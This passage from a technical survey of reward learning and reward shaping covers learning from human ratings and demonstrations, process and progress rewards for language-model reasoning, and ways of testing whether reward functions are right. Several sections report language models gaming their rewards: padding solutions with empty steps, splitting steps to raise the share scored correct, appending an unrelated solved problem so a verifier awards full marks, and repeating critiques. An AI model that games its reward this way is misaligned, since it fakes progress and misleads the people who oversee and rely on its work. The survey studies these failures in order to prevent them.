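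An earlier method by White and others set boundaries between the classes and pulled the predicted returns of all "good" clips towards a single value. This could exclude the person's true reward function if some good clips were much better than others. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if people rate without errors, R4's loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that put every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one. In their experiments on simulated robots, R4 matched or outperformed existing methods that learn from ratings or comparisons. It also outperformed White's method with ratings from real people. These people varied a lot in how they rated, but they found the work easy.

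R4 lets the classes change during training. At first nearly all the behaviour is bad, so people can use several classes to distinguish bad from terrible. As the learner improves, these classes merge into one, and new ones appear at the top. This resembles a trainer's rising standard, but the order of the clips never reverses, so a single fixed reward function can still explain all the ratings.

The method still assumes that people rate each clip according to the sum of its rewards. The objection about where a clip starts and ends therefore also applies here, at least when people rate short clips from the middle of an attempt.

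### What the feedback can't settle

Even unlimited, error-free feedback may fit many different reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, by Skalse and others, studies this problem systematically. The answer depends on the kind of feedback, as three simple changes to a reward function show:

| Change | Choices by total reward | Choices by regret | Demonstrations of the best behaviour |
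|---|---|---|---|
| Double every reward | Same favourite, chosen more consistently | Same favourite, chosen more consistently | No change |
| Add 2 points to every step | No change if clips are equally long | May change if attempts can end early | May change if attempts can end early |
| Add potential-based shaping | May change, unless both clips start and end in the same states | No change | No change |

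The first row means that a system can't distinguish a person with strong preferences from one with weak preferences who chooses carefully. This is usually harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy.

In the last row, shaping adds the change in potential between a clip's start and end to the clip's total reward (ignoring discounting). Two clips with the same start and end gain the same amount, but shaping can change which of two clips has the higher total if they end in different places. Shaping does not change advantages, regret or the best behaviour.

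Even when people choose by total reward and never make mistakes, a learner may be unable to infer the best action from their choices. In an example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper, a safe action gives 0 points, while a risky one has a 50% chance of losing 10 points and a 50% chance of winning a prize. A person who compares the outcomes prefers the prize to safety and safety to the loss, whether the prize is worth 9 points or 11. But the risky action is worth −0.5 points on average with the 9-point prize and +0.5 with the 11-point prize, so the learner can't determine from these preferences whether to take the risk.

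Inconsistent choices can help here. If people pick the prize over safety slightly more often when it is worth 11 points, the system can estimate the prize's size from those frequencies. Skalse and others offer another solution, which is to have people compare gambles instead of single outcomes. A person who chooses by regret already judges the gamble, so they prefer the risky action when the prize is 11 points, even in a clip where the gamble loses.

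Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based choices always contain enough information to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. No clip can have a regret below zero, and the clips with zero regret are exactly those made up of best actions. Any reward function that explains all the choices must give zero regret to the same clips, so the same actions must be best under it. The proof assumes that people compare every possible pair of clips infinitely many times.

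The theorem also covers only the world in which people made their choices. Suppose a robot learns that the left door out of the hall has an advantage of 0 and the right door has an advantage of −2, because the left door leads to the closet. If a builder then swaps the rooms, a robot using those advantages will still go left, even though the closet is now on the right. The original reward function, 10 points for delivering the slippers, would still be correct. So the ambiguity can matter a great deal if the house changes, though it does little harm otherwise.

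### Demonstrations meant as lessons

A person can do the task while the robot watches, instead of choosing between the robot's attempts. Inferring a reward function from these demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual method assumes that the demonstrator tends to choose actions with high returns under the true reward function, then looks for a reward function that makes the demonstration likely.

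People behave somewhat differently when they are teaching a task than when they are simply doing it. *Showing versus Doing* (2016), by Mark Ho and others, compared the two. People who were showing someone else how to do a task changed their behaviour to make the goal clearer, and even standard learning algorithms learned more from their demonstrations.

Suppose a robot watches its owner walk across the hall to a closet and has to infer whether the rug is off limits. Two equally short routes lead to the closet, and only one crosses the rug. If the rug is off limits, the owner always avoids it. If it isn't, an owner who is just fetching something crosses it half the time, but an owner who wants to show that it's safe might cross it 90% of the time.

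The robot sees the owner avoid the rug. If it started out undecided and assumes the owner is just fetching something, the probability that the rug is off limits is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 67%. If it assumes the owner is teaching, the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or 91%, because a teacher would probably have crossed a safe rug.

*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to learners with many adjustable parameters. At each step, the teacher picks the example from a small batch that should bring the learner closest to the right answer. A teacher-aware learner uses the example and also infers why the teacher picked it, whereas an ordinary learner uses only the example.

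For instance, a robot might give mud a reward of 0 when the correct value is −4. The teacher can choose among three examples, which would move the robot's estimate to −1, −3 or −8, and picks the second because −3 is closest to −4. An ordinary learner updates its estimate to −3. A teacher-aware learner, which also accounts for how the teacher chooses, can infer that the correct value lies between −2 and −5.5, because outside that range another example would have been better. Yuan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a teacher-aware learner improves faster than an ordinary one. They also report an advantage in experiments with human teachers.

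This inference goes wrong if the person isn't teaching. If the owner was just fetching something, the robot that is 91% sure about the rug should be only 67% sure, and may avoid a good route afterwards. The opposite mistake does less damage in this example. A robot that doesn't realise it is being taught reaches 67% when it could have reached 91%, but it still favours the right conclusion. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), argue that this holds more generally, and that a robot which doesn't know whether someone is teaching is safer taking the demonstration literally.

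### Choosing what to show, and where

A teacher can also choose what kind of feedback to give and where to give it. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare four kinds: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections (a person improves on the robot's route) and emergency stops (a person halts the robot). If the teacher makes no mistakes, all four reduce to statements that one route has at least as high a return as another. Each statement rules out some possible reward functions.

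With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate reward functions, because each demonstration implies that its route is at least as good as every alternative from the same start. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because a person can compare any two routes, including two bad ones, whereas demonstrations of only the best behaviour don't show which of the other routes is worse.

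However, even unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough to infer the reward function. If every route through a house crosses exactly one patch of mud, the mud lowers every route's total reward equally (ignoring discounting), so a teacher's feedback on those routes can't show how bad mud is. Feedback in a second house, where the robot can avoid the mud by taking a longer route, can show this. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this result for reward functions that are weighted sums of features.

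Their algorithm, HSCOT, first selects a few environments that together reveal as much as possible about the reward function. It then picks the feedback within them that rules out the most remaining candidate reward functions. They tested it on 50 small grid worlds and 50 layouts of a maze with lava, holding out ten of each to test whether the learned rewards transferred. In the unseen grid worlds, the learned rewards always led to the best possible behaviour, whichever kind of feedback HSCOT used. In the unseen lava mazes, behaviour was close to the best possible. Rewards learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to clearly worse behaviour in both.

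HSCOT also needed fewer environments in the grid worlds, an average of 4.3 compared with 5.2 for demonstrations. Random comparisons did particularly badly in the lava mazes because two random routes rarely differ in whether they touch lava. Emergency stops worked better there because they tended to come just before the robot entered the lava.

The teacher in these experiments is a program that already knows the true reward function and how every training environment works. A person who knew that much could write down the reward function. The results therefore show how much well-chosen examples can improve on random ones, but not whether real people could choose them. Someone who only recognises good behaviour when they see it may not know which house would reveal what they have failed to teach.

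## Shaped and scheduled rewards in training language models

In most reinforcement learning for language models, the model's whole answer to a question gets a single score, even though it may be hundreds of words long. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists the usual sources of that score: a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, another language model acting as judge, or an automatic check of the final answer. The state is the question plus the text so far. An action adds the next token (a word or part of a word) or, in a coarser description, the next step of reasoning.

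In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same question. The credit each answer receives, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A right answer therefore receives less credit as the model masters the question, much as a trainer gives fewer treats as an animal learns. If two of eight answers are right and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the right ones have an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. When seven are right, a right answer's advantage is 0.38, and when all eight are right it is 0.

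GRPO's weakness is that it gives every token in an answer the same credit. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that a solution with a slip in its last step is penalised for its good steps too. If all eight answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

### Paying for each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution. It learns from labelled steps, which are expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used collection took 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems. A cheaper way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution from that step several times and count how often it reaches the right answer.

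Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added such step scores to the reward for a correct answer. They trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which solved 24.9% of the test problems before training. With only the reward for correct answers, it reached 30.6%. With the step scores added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the training data. One solution, to a question about a number sequence, earned a return of 146. It began with plausible steps scored above 0.9 and trailed off into steps like "Step nothing", which scored 0.13.

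Every step score in that solution was positive, so every extra step raised the total. In these experiments a correct answer was worth 5 points, less than the total for 39 empty steps at 0.13 each. This is as harmful as a positive reward cycle, though it isn't strictly a cycle, because the text keeps growing and so the model never returns to an earlier state.

Rewarding the proportion of correct steps doesn't solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward based 40% on the share of steps marked correct and 60% on the judgment of the whole solution. If one of four steps is wrong, the share is 75%. Splitting the three correct steps into fifteen trivial ones raises it to 94%, and the model learned to do this. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put whole solutions into a single step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning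 with Reward Models* (2025) reports both behaviors in other studies.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes training collapse to adding up the scores of a solution's steps, and uses the lowest step score instead. If the steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, the sum is 1.9 and the minimum is −0.5. Ten more steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 10.9 but leave the minimum unchanged. With sums, training collapsed almost immediately, because steps that only planned the solution scored well and the model learned to write nothing else. With minimums, the model matched one trained on answer checks after about 30% as many training steps. The best model also used a small proportion of answer checks. However, the checker wrongly accepted some long, repetitive answers, which could ruin a training run within five updates.

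Gao and colleagues proposed two other repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so good steps get no reward and bad ones get a negative reward. The second, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's. The last step gets no step reward, and scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 for the steps before it become rewards of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8. The rewards from any of these steps onwards add up to that step's score. Delta therefore makes the learner short-sighted about step scores, as TAMER was about praise, but the reward for the final answer still counts at every step. With both repairs, the model reached 31.4%, less than a percentage point above the result without step scores.

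### Paying for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, changed what the step reward measures. They pay for the change in the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Suppose that chance is 20% at the start of a solution:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward for the chance itself | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the equation | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
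| Restate the question | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Solve the equation | 90% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Give the right answer | 100% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Restating the question earns half a point in one column and nothing in the other. The progress rewards always add up to the final chance of success minus the initial chance, however many steps the solution has. They are potential-based shaping rewards with γ = 1 and that chance as the potential.

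Progress is also an advantage. Adding a step to a text has only one possible result, so the step's value is the value of the longer text, and its advantage is that value minus the value of the shorter text.

The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. If the model in training finishes it, the progress reward adds nothing new, because the algorithm already credits each step with its advantage on average. Adding α times the same advantage only makes the average update 1 + α times as large. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a second model, the prover. The measured progress is almost zero at every step if the prover is very strong, because it can recover from any step, or very weak, because it never succeeds.

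One way to get a suitable prover is to give the original model K attempts and keep the best. If the model succeeds in one attempt with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For example, if two steps leave the model with chances of 10% and 30%, four attempts raise these to 34% and 76%, which roughly doubles the gap between the steps. With 32 attempts, the chances become 97% and almost 100%, and the gap nearly vanishes. When Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked best.

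The reinforcement learning experiments used models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Models trained with progress rewards were over 7 percentage points more accurate than models rewarded only for the outcome, and they reached the outcome-only models' accuracy about five to six times sooner. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both sizes.

These gains come with a weaker guarantee than the link to potentials suggests. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with the outcome and its own progress, but not with the progress of later steps. If they included later steps, the progress terms would add up to the outcome minus the prover's chance of success at that point, and on average the model would learn only what it could from the outcome alone. Leaving them out speeds up learning, but it also means the theorem no longer applies. A step that suits the prover but not the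 model can get too much credit, and their analysis requires that the two not disagree too strongly.

More recent methods mostly look for measures of progress that take fewer resources. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO-VPS, which tracks the probability of the correct answer at the end of each segment, without a separately trained reward model. To measure whether using a tool helped, *TACO* (2026) scores a probe of the model's answer at two points and rewards the difference. It uses the potential-based guarantee to justify the form of the reward, but doesn't claim that the guarantee covers the whole system, since the probe is approximate and GRPO rescales the result. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives an action before and after reinforcement learning, and proves that their ratio can recover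 the optimal policy's advantage. When used to choose among finished attempts, this measure beat process reward models trained for the task.

Step scores can also help when every answer in a group is wrong. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centres the scores of wrong answers on zero before adding them to the outcome's advantage. The model can then learn which wrong answers were better, but wrong answers as a group gain no advantage from sounding reasonable.

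### What the extra feedback costs

Singh and colleagues asked whether step rewards are worth the computing time. They cut each solution into six segments, had a model finish it four times from each cut, and rewarded each segment by how much the success rate changed across it. After the same number of updates, a small Qwen model trained this way scored 1.5 percentage points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

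But those trial endings made up 91% of the text the system generated. For the same amount of generated text, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates, while training with the progress reward made 50 and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, the gap was 7.8 points with four trial endings per cut and 2.2 points with one.

This doesn't refute Setlur and colleagues, who trained a verifier to predict progress in advance and used a separate prover. But they measured their speed-up in training steps, which leaves out the work of collecting the verifier's training data. Singh and colleagues ran their compute-matched tests only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. Knowing which step went wrong might help more with a larger model or a much longer solution.

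### Flattening a high score

Where no automatic check exists, the score usually comes from a reward model, and the main danger is that the policy finds answers that score far better than they deserve. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, bend the score so that very high values bring little extra reward:

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

Here r is the reward model's score for the new answer and r_ref is its score for an answer that the starting model gave to the same question. The result is the reward model's Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer would be preferred to the old one.

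If the old answer scored 2, a new answer that also scores 2 gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 4 gets 0.88. Raising the new answer's score from 8 to 12 adds only about 0.002. The curve is steepest at the start, where Fu and colleagues found optimisation safer, and nearly flat where exploitation tends to happen.

Bending preserves the order of any two answers but can change which policy is best. A policy that scores 12 half the time and 0 the other half averages 6, which beats a policy that always scores 5. After bending, the first policy averages 0.56 and the second 0.95, so the second is better. An engineer who distrusts scores of 12 will want this change, but bending, unlike a potential-based hint, changes the objective.

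Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B for one pass through a set of questions and had another language model compare its answers with the starting model's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after correcting for answer length, the model trained on bent rewards won 70.8% of comparisons, while the model trained on raw scores won 0.1%. A model trained on scores rescaled between their running minimum and maximum did nearly as well as the one trained on bent rewards, winning 67.0%.

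The 0.1% comes from a model whose training had already collapsed. Stopping earlier could have yielded a much better model, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that bending the scores does little for the best model found during a run. It mainly lengthens the period in which stopping is safe. It also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic for extreme scores to destabilise, and on Qwen3-4B, where raw scores caused no obvious collapse.

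### A learned hint and its guarantee

In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) tried to learn a shaping term for whole answers. The system, MeRLa, trains a small network on 64 auxiliary tasks to help distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, with a penalty that keeps the network's output close to potential-based form. It then freezes the network and adds 0.3 times its output to the reward model's score.

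According to Chu, the guarantee that the best policy stays the same holds exactly only when this penalty is zero. The penalty ended at 0.0034, and Chu calculates that its effect on the ranking of answers at that value is negligible.

The damage to the guarantee is probably much greater. Ignoring discounting, a potential-based term adds up to Φ(finished answer) − Φ(question) over a whole answer. Chu's proof treats this total as independent of the policy, but the policy chooses the finished answer. An engineer could write any score for finished answers in this form, so a penalty of zero wouldn't guarantee much either.

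Grześ's rule, which sets the potential to zero at the end, would restore the guarantee. But the term would then be the same for every answer to a question, and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group's average. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) has the same leftover term, since its shaping reward reduces to a bonus for the final response.

Yet with GRPO, MeRLa raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 84.3% to 90.8% and accuracy on a mathematics test from 44.5% to 53.4%, averaged over three runs of one model. A hint that cancelled out could not have produced these gains, so the network seems to have supplied useful extra reward. An engineer should check that reward for exploitation, like any other.

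### Changing the reward on a timetable

*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) compared fixed and scheduled rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The strict fixed reward gave 1 point for the right answer, plus a little for the right format. The graded fixed reward combined closeness to the right number, the model's confidence in its text, signs of reasoning such as length and mathematical symbols, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. The two scheduled rewards mixed these, one shifting from strict to graded and the other from graded to strict between steps 50 and 150 of a 200-step run.

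Qwen3-4B solved 40% of the test problems after training on the strict reward, 28% after the graded one, and 33% after either mixture. The model trained on the graded reward quickly improved the easy parts of its score, such as confidence, without getting many more answers right.

The test had only 100 problems, and Sahoo ran each version once. A gap of 7 points is therefore about one standard error and a gap of 12 is less than two, so chance could account for the whole ranking. Sahoo claims in the abstract that the mixtures made training more stable than either fixed reward did, but by the study's own measure the graded reward was more stable than both mixtures. The timetable also did not depend on how well the model was doing, and the graded reward was a set of rough proxies, so a failure here is weak evidence against a schedule that raises the standard when the learner is ready.

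*Chart-RVR* (2025), which trained models to reason about charts, used a schedule to prevent problems caused by rewarding longer reasoning. The reward made some small models pad their answers with blank lines or repeated steps, and training could collapse permanently. The researchers turned the length reward into a warm start that encouraged longer answers gradually, and gave no reward to answers with more than five line breaks in a row.

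An engineer can also leave the reward alone and change the problems, as Tong and colleagues' adaptive teacher did. Singh and colleagues had a simple predictor estimate the model's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems. The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, so they trained it on the six problems closest to 50%, plus two chosen at random. For the same amount of generated text, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another. The gains held up with new random seeds and new problems, though doubling the initial learning rate instead came within half a point of them. This is stronger evidence than Sahoo's that matching training to the learner's ability helps modestly.

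### Marking schemes and written criticism

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) scores answers to a mathematics problem much as a schoolteacher might mark an essay using a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A language model gives an answer partial credit for each of five key parts of the reference solution that it contains. This rewards the learner for partial progress when it almost never produces a complete solution. The researchers could make the rubric accurate because they studied a single problem. Writing one for every question in a large training set would be harder.

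Chu tested a looser version that used a weighted sum of scores from five reward models, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, reasoning and fluency. Even without MeRLa, this raised the win rate from 84.3% to 88.5% and mathematics accuracy from 44.5% to 51.7%. But a trained network still scored each criterion, so nobody could find mistakes by reading the scoring rules.

Having a verifier explain its judgements may help more than splitting the reward across steps. Rahman and colleagues trained one verifier to judge each step and another to write a reason before each judgement. In both cases, they used only the final verdict as the reward. On three mathematics tests, models trained with the second verifier averaged 41.1%, compared with 34.0% for the first and 38% for models rewarded for matching the correct answers. Without strict rules on format, however, a model learned to append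 an unrelated problem it had already solved. The verifier graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real questions fell to almost zero.

Models can also exploit rewards based on people's written criticism. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to judge answers by writing critiques, and rewarded critiques that resembled those of human reviewers. When the reward depended on how many of the reviewers' points appeared, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised irrelevant critiques worked for longer, until the model began repeating identical ones. Its reward for critiques then rose while its reward for correct judgements fell. The researchers then instructed the program that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

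### When the reward model goes stale

A reward model usually learns from answers that an earlier version of the policy wrote. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of text that nobody judged. Gao and colleagues' model ended up writing steps of one word or an emoji. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that step rewards climbed quickly as answers became repetitive and less accurate, and that tying each step's reward to the final outcome reduced the problem.

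A frozen reward model doesn't always fail. Setlur and colleagues found that their fixed verifiers still helped, even though the model in training surpassed the provers within a few updates. They expected updating the prover to help more, but didn't test this.

*Length Value Model* (2026) uses predictions of an answer's length as a potential. It recommends keeping the predictor fixed, because the usual guarantee doesn't directly apply if the predictor changes along with the policy. Devlin and Kudenko's time-varying potentials can restore the guarantee.

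An updated reward needs information from outside the model. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, a standard that changes as the model does. At first this worked about as well as checking the answers, but after 150 steps the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

People can supply that information in repeated rounds by comparing answers from the current model, and an engineer can then use their comparisons to refit the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training. As the answers improve, one that would have won in the first round may lose in the third, much as a trainer stops giving a dog treats for its early efforts.

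The refitted model only partly resembles a live teacher. It still scores all answers on one scale, so a habit the policy mastered long ago still earns reward. Nobody corrects the policy between rounds, either. In Fu and colleagues' run with Gemma2-9B on raw scores, exploitation began after about 1,500 training steps and the win rate had fallen to zero soon after 2,600, so a second round of comparisons at step 3,000 would have come too late.

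## Testing whether a reward function matches what its author meant

An engineer usually tests a reward function by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. If the slipper robot delivers the slippers, the reward function seems right. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that this test takes a lot of computing time and can make a good reward function look bad or a bad one look good.

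A correct reward function can fail the test because the algorithm didn't optimise it, or because the settings didn't suit it. In Booth and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty world, the same reward function did well at one discount factor and badly at another. An engineer who sees only the failure can't tell whether to repair the reward, the algorithm or the settings.

A wrong reward function can also pass. Suppose the owner wants the slippers delivered, doesn't mind if they stay in the closet, and certainly doesn't want them in the bath. The engineer carelessly gives 10 points for delivering them, 2 for the bath and 1 for the closet. In every test the robot delivers the slippers, because that earns the most. Then one day the owner locks the bedroom door, and the robot puts the slippers in the bath. (Gleave and colleagues make the same point with three unnamed states.)

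### When a stronger learner arrives

A flawed reward function may also pass a test because the learner is too weak to exploit the flaw. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling automated cars, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy and scored the policies by the reward they intended. They made the learners stronger mostly by using larger neural networks.

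In one task, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the program controls some of them. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the proxy favoured a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, so testing the proxy on them would not have revealed its flaw. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

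For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the learners grew stronger. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, so the drop was hard to predict from smaller networks. The insulin task is a debatable case among the five. Its proxy was the patient's health risk, and its "true" reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and many doctors would call that an improvement.

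Checking that a proxy usually agrees with the true reward isn't enough either. In most of the tasks Pan and colleagues examined, the two were positively correlated, but policies still exploited the difference. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

Later work on language models suggests that a policy's size alone doesn't determine how much it exploits its reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models of two sizes against learned reward models, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The larger policy didn't exploit the reward models noticeably more than the smaller one. Exploitation depended on how far training had moved the policy from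 its starting point. Pan and colleagues saw something similar in Riverraid, where longer training on one proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A good result after a short training run is therefore weak evidence that a longer run will also go well.

### Ranking a crash, a safe trip and a parked car

Engineers can find some mistakes in a reward function without training an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend writing down a few outcomes that everybody would rank the same way and calculating the return of each. If the returns don't follow that ranking, the reward function is wrong, regardless of the learning algorithm.

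For a self-driving car, one such outcome is a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and another is a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a simple reward function that scores the crashed trip higher. The car earns 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 point for crashing, so it has 3 points after four stretches and a crash, while the parked car has 0.

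Published reward functions have the same flaw. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail, often writing to the authors for missing information. Nine of the ten gave enough detail for the calculation, and the reward functions in seven of them gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven gave 1 point per metre of progress. On a 1-kilometre route, the car that crashed halfway scored about 501 points and the parked car scored none.

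The other two reward functions ranked the crash last, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would tolerate. Suppose a car finishes its trip safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(safe trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return, without discounting. One of the two papers, by Isele and others, trained a car to cross a junction. Each step of 0.2 seconds lost 0.01 points, a collision lost 10, and reaching the other side earned 1. Knox and colleagues assumed that a safe crossing takes 4 seconds, and the task had a time limit of 20 seconds. The returns are then:

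| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe crossing | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Parked until time runs out | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1), or 0.835, which is about five safe crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so under this reward function driving is better than staying parked if the car covers more than about 110 metres per collision.

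None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest allowed about one crash per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the crash rate the researchers estimated for those teenagers. By the same calculation, the junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points, not 10, to require driving even as safe as the teenagers'. The designers presumably thought a penalty of 10 was large because they compared it with a prize of 1, not with the rewards from thousands of uneventful crossings.

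The distances are rough because Knox and colleagues had to estimate some speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where crashes injure nobody. But the distances for these rewards are so far from those for ordinary drivers that better estimates would hardly close the gap.

A realistic penalty might teach an untrained car never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. This schedule is incremental, like an animal trainer's, but the engineer sets the final standard before training starts.

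At least 13 of the 19 papers used rewards that included hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Eight of these were among the ten papers that the researchers studied closely, and none of the eight separated the hints from the task's own reward or discussed whether the hints were safe. All eight teams that described their design process used trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving research still gave too little attention to designing rewards.

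These checks need only a calculator and some agreement about outcomes. They can prove a reward function wrong, but a flawed one can still pass if nobody thinks of the right outcomes to compare. Knox suggests making the checks easier by choosing rewards whose total has a plain meaning. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, its total reward is minus the number of steps it took.

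### Distances between reward functions

Researchers often test reward-learning methods on tasks where they already know the true reward function. Directly comparing the learned rewards with the true ones is misleading, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not the best policy.

Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes both differences before it compares anything. It has three steps:

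1. Adjust each reward function to cancel any potential-based shaping.
2. Calculate the correlation, ρ, between the two adjusted functions over a sample of moves.
3. Convert this to a distance, √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2), which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for exact opposites.

The correlation takes care of scale, since doubling one set of numbers doesn't change it. For the first step, let M(s) be the average reward for a random action from state s to a randomly chosen next state, and let M be the average of that over all starting states. The adjusted reward for a move from s to s′ is

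R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM

If an engineer raises the potential of s, the reward for every move out of s falls, and so does the average reward, M(s). Subtracting M(s) cancels the change. The term γM(s′) likewise cancels the effect of changing the potential of s′.

The four-cell corridor from earlier is an example. Its potentials were −3, −2, −1 and 0, with γ = 0.9, and the shaping reward for stepping from cell 0 to cell 1 was 1.2. If all four cells are equally likely, the average shaping reward is 1.65 from cell 0, 0.65 from cell 1 and 0.15 overall. The adjusted reward for this step is 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.65 − 1.65 − 0.9 × 0.15 = 0, so the adjustment has removed the shaping.

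EPIC can also detect differences between reward functions that don't show up in a trained policy's behavior. In one small grid, two reward functions have the same best route as long as every move succeeds. If the floor is slippery, one of them favors a longer route that stays clear of a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27.

In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between each of four learned reward functions and the true one. Two had distances below 0.1, and policies trained on them did about as well as those trained on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies did badly. The distances also predicted performance after the researchers moved the maze's wall. A theorem limits how much return a policy can lose for a given distance, but the limit is loose because it includes a factor of 16 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 1,600 when γ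 = 0.99.

### Repairs to EPIC

The averages in the corridor include jumps from cell 0 straight to cell 3, which no learner can make. This doesn't matter for a reward function written as a formula, but a learned reward model was never trained on such jumps and may give them any value. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*.

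DARD, a distance between reward functions, averages over next states that are possible according to a model of the environment. In a test task where the learner has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, policies trained with one learned reward model were at least as good as those trained with the true reward. Yet that model's distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC, compared with 0.03 under DARD.

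On a second task, with a robot arm, a reward model learned from comparisons was slightly closer to the true reward function under EPIC than one fitted directly to reward values. But the model learned from comparisons led to an average return of only 33, compared with 82 for the other. DARD ranked the two correctly, though its distances (0.064 and 0.050, respectively) gave little indication of how much their performance would differ.

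DARD relies on the possible moves staying the same after training, so unlike EPIC, it can't account for a different environment. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unreliable where neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same reward, because small errors in the reward model then dominate the comparison.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) wanted a distance between reward functions that measures exactly how much can go wrong. They noticed that EPIC and DARD treat some equivalent rewards as different. For example, suppose a robot pushes a door that opens half the time. Giving 10 points when it opens and 0 when it doesn't has the same average as giving 5 points either way, so every policy has the same expected reward under both.

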